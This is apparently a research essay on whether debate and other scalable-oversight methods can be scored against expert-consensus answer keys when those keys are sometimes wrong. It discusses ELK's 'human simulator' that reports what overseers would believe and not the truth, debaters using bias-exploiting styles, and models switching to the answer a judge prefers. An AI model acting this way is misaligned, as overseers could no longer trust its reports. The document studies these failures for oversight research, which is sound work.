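High agreement between fact-checkers means less when almost every claim they review is false. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 8.0% of the verdicts in Altuncu and colleagues' collection of 118,112 checked claims are "true". Two fact-checkers who each rejected 90% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time. The share of true verdicts is low because most organisations look for suspicious claims to check. Wisconsin Watch, which instead answers readers' questions, rates 73.7% of the claims it checks as true.

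Checkers agree less often about accurate claims than about misleading ones. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared contributors to Community Notes, the system in which Twitter users add corrections to posts, with users who replied to posts by citing professional fact-checks. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on 80.2% of the posts both had checked, and matched much more often on misleading posts than on others.

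Most fact-checked claims also have only one verdict, so the label depends on one team's judgment. In Altuncu and colleagues' collection, about 6% of the claims overlap with a check by another organisation, and these tend to be popular claims that many people have already examined. Several fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) found it hard to explain exactly how they reach a verdict, and one referred to instinct, although they named evidence as the basis when pressed.

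Experts agree much less when they have to judge difficult claims separately. For *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators checked factual claims in AI news reporting, and their agreement had an alpha of only 0.39. A top tier of experts then decided the final labels and reviewed more than 200 cases in which an AI judge had called a claim false and the evaluators had called it true. In 60% of these, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One report, for instance, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The AI caught this error but would have been marked wrong against the evaluators' original labels.

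Five medical experts had similar trouble in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), where they each judged five claims using the same research abstracts. On three claims, they all said that none of the abstracts was relevant. On the other two, they reached that conclusion in half of the ten judgments, so they disagreed about whether there was any evidence to assess. A study that needs a true or false label for every claim has to leave such cases out or force an answer.

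### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

Fact-checkers can also agree with each other and all be too confident. In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. Friedman recounts in *Checking the Fact Checkers* that PolitiFact argued an altered virus would have signs of the alteration in its genome, and that experts writing in a leading journal had found none. PolitiFact withdrew the check on 17 May 2021, explaining that its sources had included researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated, and that their view was now "more widely disputed".

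Others revised their positions around the same time. Later that month, Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. The Washington Post corrected a 2020 article that had described a senator's suggestion of a laboratory origin as a debunked conspiracy theory, and noted that nobody had determined the origin of the virus, either in 2020 or since. A few days before PolitiFact's change, 18 scientists had published a letter in *Science* arguing that an accidental release and a natural origin were both still viable.

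PolitiFact changed its position from "false" to "undecided", although the genome had not changed. The main mistake in 2020 was to treat the published opinion of a few specialists as a settled consensus. The reports also often confused the claim that the virus was engineered with the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, but a natural virus could also escape from a laboratory that was studying it.

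In the COVID-19 debate study, Rahman and colleagues described the mainstream group of judges as holding the scientific consensus, and classified others as sceptics partly because they believed the virus was man-made. PolitiFact had withdrawn its verdict against that belief four years earlier. The belief may well be false, but holding it is not the same kind of error as thinking that vaccines don't work.

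### How often is an established medical practice wrong?

Medicine has some of the best data on how often experts change their minds, because randomised trials regularly test treatments that doctors already use. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found that the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

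One of the rejected practices was vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra to relieve pain. Patients often felt better afterwards, and it was plausible that the cement helped by stabilising the bone. In 2009, two trials compared it with a sham procedure and found that patients improved about as much without the cement.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search to two more journals, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, and to later years. They found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. This is lower than 40% mainly because the 3,017 trials include tests of new treatments, so the 13% figure is not an estimate of how many established practices are wrong.

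Neither is 40%, because researchers do not choose practices to test at random. A trial is expensive, and it is ethical only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Suppose that a share *p* of all established practices is wrong, and that a wrong practice is *k* times as likely as a sound one to end up in a published trial. The share of wrong practices among those tested is then

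*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If *s* is 40% and trials were chosen at random (*k* = 1), *p* would also be 40%. If wrong practices were three times as likely to be tested as correct ones, *p* would be 18%, and if they were ten times as likely, about 6%. Nobody has measured *k*, so the data are compatible with a wide range of error rates.

The rate is probably lower in science as a whole than in medicine. It is unusually hard to tell whether a treatment helps, since patients often recover anyway and the benefits may be small. Doctors also have to treat people before the evidence is complete. Many use a treatment because it seems the best option, without being sure it works, so a reversed practice doesn't always mean that a firm consensus was wrong.

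These counts are also biased in the opposite direction, because researchers are unlikely to test a practice that nobody doubts. Errors that the whole profession shares may therefore never appear in the counts, and for such errors *k* could be below 1.

### When is agreement good evidence?

The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, argues that agreement is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions. Different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. The specialists must mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence, since otherwise they may only seem to agree. They must also be socially diverse, so that a common interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain their agreement.

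Bayes' rule makes the reasoning more precise. If *T* means that a claim is true and *C* that specialists reach a consensus on it, then

odds of *T* given *C* = prior odds of *T* × P(*C* | *T*) / P(*C* | not *T*).

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and specialists would reach a consensus in its favor 60% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. A consensus then raises the probability that the claim is true to 95%. If a shared bias raised the 3% to 30%, the probability would be only 67%. Miller's conditions are reasons to think a false consensus was unlikely to form.

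The link between smoking and lung cancer easily meets these conditions. Studies of smokers, experiments on animals and the chemistry of tobacco smoke all support it, and researchers in many countries accepted it despite the tobacco industry's efforts to create doubt. The 2020 consensus that the COVID-19 virus was not engineered was much weaker. It depended mostly on one line of evidence, the genome, and many of the people best able to interpret it worked in a field whose reputation would have suffered from a laboratory accident.

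In *Why Trust Science?*, Naomi Oreskes (2019) puts more weight on how a community reaches agreement. She argues that scientific claims are reliable when a diverse community has criticised them thoroughly. To test this, she examines cases where science seems to have gone wrong. In the 1870s, for example, the American physician Edward Clarke argued that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi collected evidence against this claim, but the medical profession was almost entirely male and was slow to take it up. Oreskes finds that in such cases experts agreed less than people now assume or ignored available evidence.

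Peter Vickers (2022) proposes a stricter test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science*. He argues that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to call it an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. In his view, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned.

Larry Laudan's 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* is the classic argument against this kind of confidence. He lists successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Kyle Stanford adds an explanation in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, but they have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced it. Agreement among experts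 gives little protection against this, since they can all miss the same idea.

The ether is a difficult case for Vickers, because almost every leading physicist of the late nineteenth century believed in it. He can reply that physics was then too small and too European a profession to meet his standard. That may be true, but the reply shows how easily a defender can disqualify a failed consensus after the fact. How much his record of no failures shows also depends on how many claims have been properly tested. If none of *n* independent cases fails, we can rule out a failure rate above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty such cases would show only that the rate is probably below 10%.

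Still, most of Laudan and Stanford's examples are theories about things that nobody could observe directly. When physicists gave up the ether, they kept their measurements of the speed of light. The examples therefore matter less for most claims in fact-checking datasets, like whether masks block droplets or sea ice has declined, which scientists can check in several independent ways. Stanford's argument is stronger against explanations, such as why a disease develops, because an unknown alternative could fit all the same observations.

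### Error rates by type of claim

No one has measured how often consensus labels are wrong across science, so any figures are rough estimates. In the ranges below, a label counts as wrong if a well-informed person with much better evidence would reject it, whether the error came from the answer key's writers or from the specialists.

| Type of claim | Estimated share of wrong labels | Most likely cause |
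|---|---|---|
| Long-established facts with several lines of evidence | Below 1% | Mistakes in wording or labelling |
| Viral claims that several fact-checkers reject | 1–5% | Treating an open question as settled |
| News claims checked against one recent paper | 5–15% | A wrong finding or a missing qualification |
| Online claims matched to encyclopedia sentences | 5–20% | Annotation errors |
| Established medical practices without a large trial | 5–20% | Mistaken specialists |

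The estimate for claims that each rest on a single recent paper draws on John Ioannidis's *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005). He followed 45 highly cited studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven (16%) and found weaker effects in seven more. Many Check-COVID claims are simpler than a claim about a treatment, which should lower the error rate. But researchers did much of the early work on COVID-19 in a hurry, and journalists and annotators then reworded the findings, which could raise it.

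The table gives CLIMATE-FEVER a lower rate than its alpha of 0.334 might suggest, because ties counted as too little information. With two voters, both had to agree before a sentence could count for or against a claim. The range for medical practices comes from the calculation above, assuming wrong practices are three to ten times as likely as sound ones to face a published trial.

These ranges do not apply to questions on which specialists are divided, such as the origin of COVID-19. The correct label for such a question is "undecided". Labeling it "true" or "false" in the answer key misrepresents the current evidence, even if that label later turns out to be right.

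At an error rate of 5–15%, between 6 and 18 of the 121 claims in the COVID-19 debate study would have the wrong label. Most of these would have a missing qualification or a weak source, which a specialist could correct today. The specialists themselves were probably wrong much less often, especially since the researchers filtered out claims whose truth depended on the date. At a rate of 1%, they would be wrong about roughly one of the 121 claims.

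## Can the score tell finding the truth from repeating the consensus?

Wrong labels distort an agreement score by an amount that depends on how many labels are wrong and how the judge answers the mislabeled claims. This amount is easy to calculate for true-or-false claims.

Suppose the answer key records expert consensus faithfully, and let *q* be the share of claims on which the consensus is right. Let *r* be the rate at which the judge accepts the consensus when it is right. Let *w* be the departure rate, the rate at which the judge rejects the consensus when it is wrong. Then

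agreement score = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*).

The term *qr* covers the claims on which the experts and the judge are both right. The term (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) covers the claims on which they are both wrong, and the judge gets full credit for those too. The judge's true accuracy, meaning the share of verdicts that are in fact correct, is

true accuracy = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

Here the last term counts the claims on which the judge rejects a mistaken consensus. Subtracting one line from the other gives

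true accuracy − agreement score = (1 − *q*)(2*w* − 1).

The factor 1 − *q* is the share of claims the experts have wrong, and it limits the size of the gap. If they are wrong on 5% of claims, the score can differ from the judge's true accuracy by at most five percentage points. The factor 2*w* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the direction of the gap. The score overstates a judge's accuracy if the judge rejects a mistaken consensus less than half the time, and understates it if the judge does so more than half the time. The same formulas hold when the key records the consensus incorrectly, with "label" in place of "consensus".

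### Four judges and one key

The table shows four judges on a set of claims where the consensus is right 90% of the time.

| Judge | *r* | *w* | Agreement score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the consensus | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Right on 95% of claims of both kinds | 95% | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Right on 70% of claims of both kinds | 70% | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

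The judge who always repeats the consensus gets a perfect score, 14 points ahead of a judge who is more often right. A judge who never makes a mistake scores only 90%. The key still has some use, since it correctly ranks the 70% judge below the other three. Its ranking errors occur between judges who copy the experts' mistakes and judges who don't.

If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of claim, scoring against the key wrongly ranks that judge below the repeater whenever the judge's accuracy is higher than *q*, meaning the judge is better than the experts. Methods of scalable oversight are supposed to make that possible.

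For judges in general, departing from the consensus improves on repeating it only if

*w* / (1 − *r*) > *q* / (1 − *q*).

When *q* is 90%, a judge has to reject a wrong consensus more than nine times as often as a right one to beat the experts. When *q* is 99%, it has to be more than 99 times as often. The judge who is right on 95% of both kinds has a ratio of 19, which is enough in the first case but far too low in the second. So on well-established facts, most people would do better to repeat the experts, and an answer key that rewards them for it does no harm.

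### Shared and independent mistakes

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an established one that also makes mistakes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that checked chest CT scans for COVID-19 against a single PCR test. By that standard, the scans detected 97% of infected patients but cleared only 25% of uninfected ones. PCR can miss early infections, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real infections.

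An imperfect standard can also make a test look better than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes a classifier that is right 80% of the time and a reference that is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74% of cases. If the classifier repeats every mistake in the reference, they agree on 90%, even though the classifier is still right only 80% of the time.

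When mistakes are independent, a researcher can correct the score. For a judge who is equally accurate on both kinds of claim,

true accuracy = (agreement score − 1 + *q*) / (2*q* − 1).

With *q* at 90%, this formula turns the score of 86% back into 95%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* examines such corrections and gives two requirements, that the reference's error rates are known and that its mistakes are independent of the test's. If the second requirement fails, the result can be impossible, as with the judge who always repeats the consensus, for whom the formula gives a true accuracy of 112.5%. The result can also be plausible but wrong. For a judge who accepts 80% of correct consensuses and rejects 40% of mistaken ones, the formula gives 85%, when the true figure is 76%.

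Independence is a poor assumption for the COVID-19 debates, because Rahman and colleagues supplied better sources for the answer in their key. If a label was wrong, the debater defending the truth had weaker sources, which made it harder for a judge to correctly reject the key. The AI debaters and judges had also learned from much of the same literature as the experts, so they probably shared some of the experts' mistakes.

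### Six claims out of 121

Researchers could avoid these assumptions by measuring the departure rate directly, but they would need many claims on which they know the key is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, about six of the 121 claims in the COVID-19 study would have wrong labels, and nobody knows which ones.

Suppose someone identified them and found that the judges had rejected three of the six labels. The 95% confidence interval for the departure rate would run from about 12% to 88%, so the judges might nearly always repeat a mistake or nearly always catch it. Even if the judges had rejected all six, the lower limit would be only 54%.

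About 22 of the study's 448 debates would have concerned the six mislabeled claims. Having several debates per claim would help establish how people respond to those six, but would help little in predicting how they respond to other mistakes, because six claims are a tiny sample of the ways an answer key can be wrong. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 96 mislabeled claims. That would require a set of roughly 1,900 claims at a 5% error rate, or 9,600 at 1%.

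The overall score doesn't show whether judges caught the key's errors or repeated them. After debates, judges agreed with the key on 70.1% of claims. If 5% of the key's labels were wrong, that score would fit judges who accepted every wrong label and 68.5% of the correct ones, which would make their true accuracy 65.1%. It would also fit judges who rejected every wrong label and accepted 73.8% of the correct ones, which would make their true accuracy 75.1%.

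*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agreed on each label, because uncertain labels can make any expert, human or AI, look worse than they are. This would be an easy improvement for debate studies, which could then give less weight to a low score on claims that divide the experts than to a low score on claims where they agree. It would not help with a mistake that all the experts share, because the mistaken claim would be in the group with the strongest agreement.

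### Reporting what a model knows or what a human would believe

Training raises the same difficulty as scoring. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some of those actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the owners would see nothing wrong. But to predict the picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent what really happened.

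The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they add a component called a reporter and train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which puts the system's information about the diamond into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but the video has been faked to show it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

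When every training label is correct, both reporters give the same answers, so training does not favour either. If people make systematic labelling mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and fits the data better. In the terms above, the human simulator has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, so it scores 100%. A direct translator in a system that knows the truth has *r* = 1 and *w* = 1, so it scores *q*. Training on the score would therefore favour the human simulator for any *q* below 1.

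Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to make training less sensitive to errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is worse than an alternative. They could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and they could recheck or discard the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. But a developer who needs 10,000 examples would want an error rate well below one in 10,000, and one who needs a billion would want about one in a billion. Fact-checking datasets probably have an error rate of a few in a hundred.

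They consider the tie a more basic obstacle than the errors, because training might produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. Debate has the same problem. When *q* = 1, every term containing *w* disappears from the formulas, and the score equals true accuracy. A better key measures accuracy more reliably on the claims it contains, but it also removes every claim on which a judge who follows the evidence would answer differently from one who follows the experts.

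A human judge in a debate can also behave like the human simulator. A person who knows little about aerosols can ignore the physics and pick the side that sounds more like a public health agency. If the labels come from the literature those agencies rely on, the judge will score well. An AI judge can use this shortcut more easily, since it has been trained on far more of that literature than a person has read and may be able to predict the label without using the debate.

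Some older evidence suggests that more capable models learn the mistakes in labels as well as the facts. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) studied image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones, so on mislabeled images they did better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. Wrong labels were too rare for correcting them to change the models' overall ranking. The result may not apply to language models judging debates, because these classifiers had trained on the same kind of labels as those in the test, which made the errors easy to learn.

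### Physics answers that the key marked wrong

Recent physics tests include a real case of an answer key marking better answers wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and a programming tool, solved 49.

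Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers thought it had failed on several more problems. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. Under the original answer key, a system that copied the specialists' mistakes would have outscored Astra on those problems.

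Such cases become a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Of the verdicts that a key marks wrong, the share that are actually right is

(1 − *q*)*w* / [(1 − *q*)*w* + *q*(1 − *r*)].

When *q* is 90%, errors in the key account for 21% of the bad marks given to a judge who is right on 70% of claims of both kinds, and 68% of those given to a judge who is right on 95%.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found an even more extreme pattern. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six widely used tests. Faulty questions or reference answers accounted for 194 of them, graders that failed to recognise a correct answer for 95, and the model's own mistakes for only 19, or 6%. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to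 78.7% after the researchers removed faulty questions and corrected the grading.

The audit also changed which model came first on two of the six tests. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first, but this is weak evidence that the original ranking was wrong. The physicists there reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones was bound to help it more than its rivals. Most of the PHYBench errors came from a grading program that didn't recognise equivalent formulas. For example, it gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) when the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

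The physicists who wrote or reviewed these answers could repeat the calculation and see that the model was right. Their errors were individual slips that other specialists would also have recognised. If a whole field shares a mistake, a second specialist will probably approve the wrong label. Reviews that check only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree also miss those where both give the same wrong answer. This is unlikely to matter much for TheoPhysEval, because the model and the key would rarely reach the same wrong number by chance. It could happen often with true-or-false claims, which have only one possible wrong answer.

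### Does the agent score difference avoid the problem?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. It gives the example of a method in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The judge would look very accurate because current models are mostly truthful, even though nobody would be overseeing the AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model tested in the paper, chose the right answer to simple mathematics problems more than 90% of the time.

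Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Experimenters run the method twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. They then calculate

agent score difference = log *p*₁ − log *p*₀,

where *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*₀ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a difference of zero, so the metric correctly exposes the method that provides no oversight.

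It also makes comparisons with consultancy fairer, because nobody has to decide how often the consultant will be wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a version of the metric on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, as the judge. Their version equals twice the gap between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge scored 1.24 when answering alone, so debate improved on no discussion by much less than it improved on consultancy.

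But the metric still depends on a correct answer key, because the experimenter must know which answer is true to calculate it. If the label is wrong, *p*₁ and *p*₀ swap and the difference changes sign, so 0.29 becomes −0.29. A method that helps an AI win when it argues for the truth then loses points on every claim the experts have wrong.

When two identical debaters argue at the same time, the metric adds no information to a score of the judge's verdict. The judge reads the same debate in both runs, so *p*₀ is 1 − *p*₁. In the earlier case, where the consensus is right 90% of the time, a judge who always gives the consensus a probability of 95% would get a measured difference of 2.94, although the true value is 2.36. A judge who always gives the truth a probability of 95% would get 2.36, although the true value is 2.94. As before, the judge who repeats the consensus is wrongly ranked above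 the judge who finds the truth.

This weakness doesn't show in school mathematics because the answers are not in doubt. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well in their experiments may do well only in domains where the true answer is available.

### When a wrong key hardly matters

A few wrong labels make little difference when *q* is close to 1 and the judges are far less accurate than the experts. Both conditions probably hold for the COVID-19 debates. If the specialists were wrong on 1% of the claims, their mistakes could change the judges' reported accuracy of 70.1% by at most one point. Chance alone could change it by about four points either way, even if every debate were independent.

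Comparisons are safer still in most cases. If two groups of judges assess the same claims, with departure rates *w*₁ and *w*₂, the difference in their true accuracy departs from the difference in their scores by

2(1 − *q*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂).

The mistakes in the key cancel out if both groups reject wrong labels equally often. Similarly, when *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated medical tests, the estimated difference between two tests was badly wrong only when one test strongly shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

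In the COVID-19 study, debate raised the judges' scores by 6.9 points. If 5% of the labels were wrong, debate could have produced that gain without making the judges more accurate only by reducing their departure rate by 69 percentage points, which is hard to believe. If 15% were wrong, a reduction of 23 points would be enough, which is more plausible because the sources favoured the key. At either error rate, debate most likely made the judges more accurate on the claims they saw.

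The protection weakens as judges improve. Suppose the experts are right 99% of the time. If a judge is right on 70% of claims, whether or not the experts are right about them, only about 2% of the verdicts scored as wrong are actually right. If the judge's accuracy rises to 99%, matching the experts', half of them are.

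## Would success on settled claims carry over to claims the experts have wrong?

An agreement score could be indirect evidence of how judges treat claims the experts have wrong. The judge never sees the answer key. If debate works because true claims survive checking better than false ones, expert opinion plays no part, and debate should work about as well when the experts are mistaken. Similarly, people trust a kitchen scale with an unknown weight after testing it on known ones.

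Success on settled claims may be a misleading guide to how debate would do on claims the experts have wrong. On nearly all settled claims, the correct answer is also the consensus, and defending the consensus could help a debater win for reasons unrelated to being right.

Suppose someone gives equal probability to three possibilities: debate favours the correct side, the consensus side, or neither. Judges have a 90% chance of scoring well on settled claims if debate favours either the correct side or the consensus side, and a 10% chance if it favours neither. A good score then raises the probability that debate favours the correct side from 33% to 47%, and does the same for the consensus side. A poor score lowers both to 9%. Failure on settled claims would therefore be strong evidence that debate doesn't favour the correct side, provided the debaters were capable, but success can't show whether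 debate favours the correct side or the consensus side.

### The argument for carry-over

The argument has four premises:

1. Debate makes judges more accurate on settled claims.
2. The correct side wins these debates because it has the better case.
3. When the experts are wrong, the correct side still has the better case, and the judge can recognise it.
4. This stays true after developers train the debaters to win.

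Human judges became more accurate in both the COVID-19 study and the debates on little-known technologies, but the results for AI judges are mixed. The argument that this success would carry over to claims the experts have wrong depends on the correct side having won because it had the better case.

A simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose that being correct adds *m* percentage points to a debater's chance of winning, and that defending the consensus adds *c*. The correct debater then wins 50 + *m* + *c* percent of the time when the consensus is right, and 50 + *m* − *c* percent when it is wrong. These are the judge's acceptance rate *r* and departure rate *w*, so

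*w* = *r* − 2*c*.

After debates, the COVID-19 judges agreed with the key about 70% of the time. If the consensus side's advantage, *c*, is 5 points, they would reject a mistaken consensus 60% of the time. If it is 15 points, they would do so only 40% of the time, though their score on settled claims would still be 70%. Real advantages don't add up this neatly, but any advantage that comes with the consensus counts twice in the gap between the two rates, because it helps the correct side on settled claims and hurts it on mistaken ones.

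### Better sources

In the COVID-19 study, the debater with the correct answer had better sources, so some of the 7-point gain may be due to *c*. When the consensus is false, the textbooks, guidelines and review articles support the wrong answer, and the dissenting debater can cite a few papers at most.

The dissenter may not have a better case. Before 2009, a debater defending vertebroplasty could cite many patients who felt better after the cement injection. The opponent could point out that no large trial had compared the treatment with a sham procedure. That is a good objection, and a careful judge might have called the treatment unproven, but no evidence at the time showed that it didn't work.

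Debate has a better chance of correcting errors that survive because experts ignore existing evidence, as doctors did with Mary Putnam Jacobi's work on women's education. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses belief in the ether as an example of a scientific error that lasted until new work forced physicists to give it up. That work was Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. A very capable AI debater might think of a missing theory during a debate, but it could not make a missing measurement.

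*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence, the whole story, and neither could bring in outside facts. The 369 judges had not read the story, and each judged one debate. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one debater's speeches in a style designed to exploit a human bias. Half of these rewrites were meant to help the culprit's accuser, and half the opponent.

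The altered style moved verdicts towards the debater who used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), regardless of which side was right. The researchers tried four styles, with estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way, which probably makes the effect larger than a casual attempt would achieve. Training debaters to win would similarly select for styles that sway judges.

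If defending the consensus brought an advantage of 8.6 points, an acceptance rate of 70% would correspond to a departure rate of only 53%. The consensus side could easily have some advantage in presentation, since teachers and science writers have spent years finding clear ways to explain the consensus view. Judges may also be slow to correct for this, because someone who finds a textbook explanation convincing has no reason to suspect a bias. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 88 people who identified which debater was using the altered style chose that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

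Being right was only a small advantage in these debates, even though the two sides had equal evidence and each story had a known solution. Judges chose the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second, or about 52% overall if the groups were of similar size. Speaking order may explain little of the gap between 63% and 41%, because each story had a fixed order and the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. Overall accuracy was low partly because the researchers paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers accused most often.

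### Debaters who already believe the consensus

Language models learn from text in which the consensus appears much more often than rival views. An AI debater therefore usually gives the consensus answer consistently when asked. If two copies of the model debate, one has to argue against the answer it would otherwise give.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether AI models are more persuasive when they defend what they believe. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four models each question five times. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. When the models debated these questions with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge, all four were more persuasive when they defended their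 beliefs.

Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That is encouraging for settled claims, but the advantage depends on what the debater believes, so it helps the truth only when the belief is true. On a claim the experts have wrong, the debater defending the consensus would be sincerely mistaken, while its opponent would be defending the truth without believing it. The 2025 study makes the same point about its own premise: a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as an honest opponent.

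The quality of the arguments may not explain the advantage. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as judge, favoured the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, even though the researchers varied which model defended that side. Perhaps the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs because it had learned from similar text. That would also make success less likely to carry over to claims the experts have wrong, because an AI judge would share the experts' mistake.

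Letting the debaters choose their sides would not solve the problem. Carro and colleagues told models that the judge held values opposed to their own, then asked which answer they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the answer the judge would prefer. If the judge accepts a mistaken consensus, giving debaters this choice could leave no debater arguing against it.

Elasky and colleagues used a format in which no debater has to defend an answer it rejects. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another, the critic, assesses whether the solution is right, and a weaker model judges. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

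Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one combination where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had begun to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis.

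Their condition predicts that if judges end up about as accurate as the critic, a critic that shares the experts' mistake will usually lead them to the wrong verdict. In the three successful combinations, the judge's performance came within 3 points of the critic's. The danger is smaller in programming, because a judge can work through a counterexample step by step, but can't test in the same way whether a drug helps patients in hospital.

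A researcher may also overestimate the critic's advantage by measuring it on settled claims. The critic has probably read the answers to many of those claims, so it knows more than a human judge. On a claim the experts have wrong, the same reading could leave the critic more firmly mistaken than someone who has never heard of the subject.

### Judges who defer

Nobody seems to have measured how often debate judges simply pick the side that sounds more like the experts. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how people defer to an AI model when they know its answer.

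The first experiment had 192 participants, who answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person could talk to an AI model that was right on three of their four questions, and everyone knew the model was usually right. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 75%. But reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the closest equivalent to a mistaken consensus.

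The second experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then searching online for about 20 minutes. Searching made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that received $15 for almost every correct answer. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed some detail in GPT-4's explanation, although a wrong answer can contain many true details.

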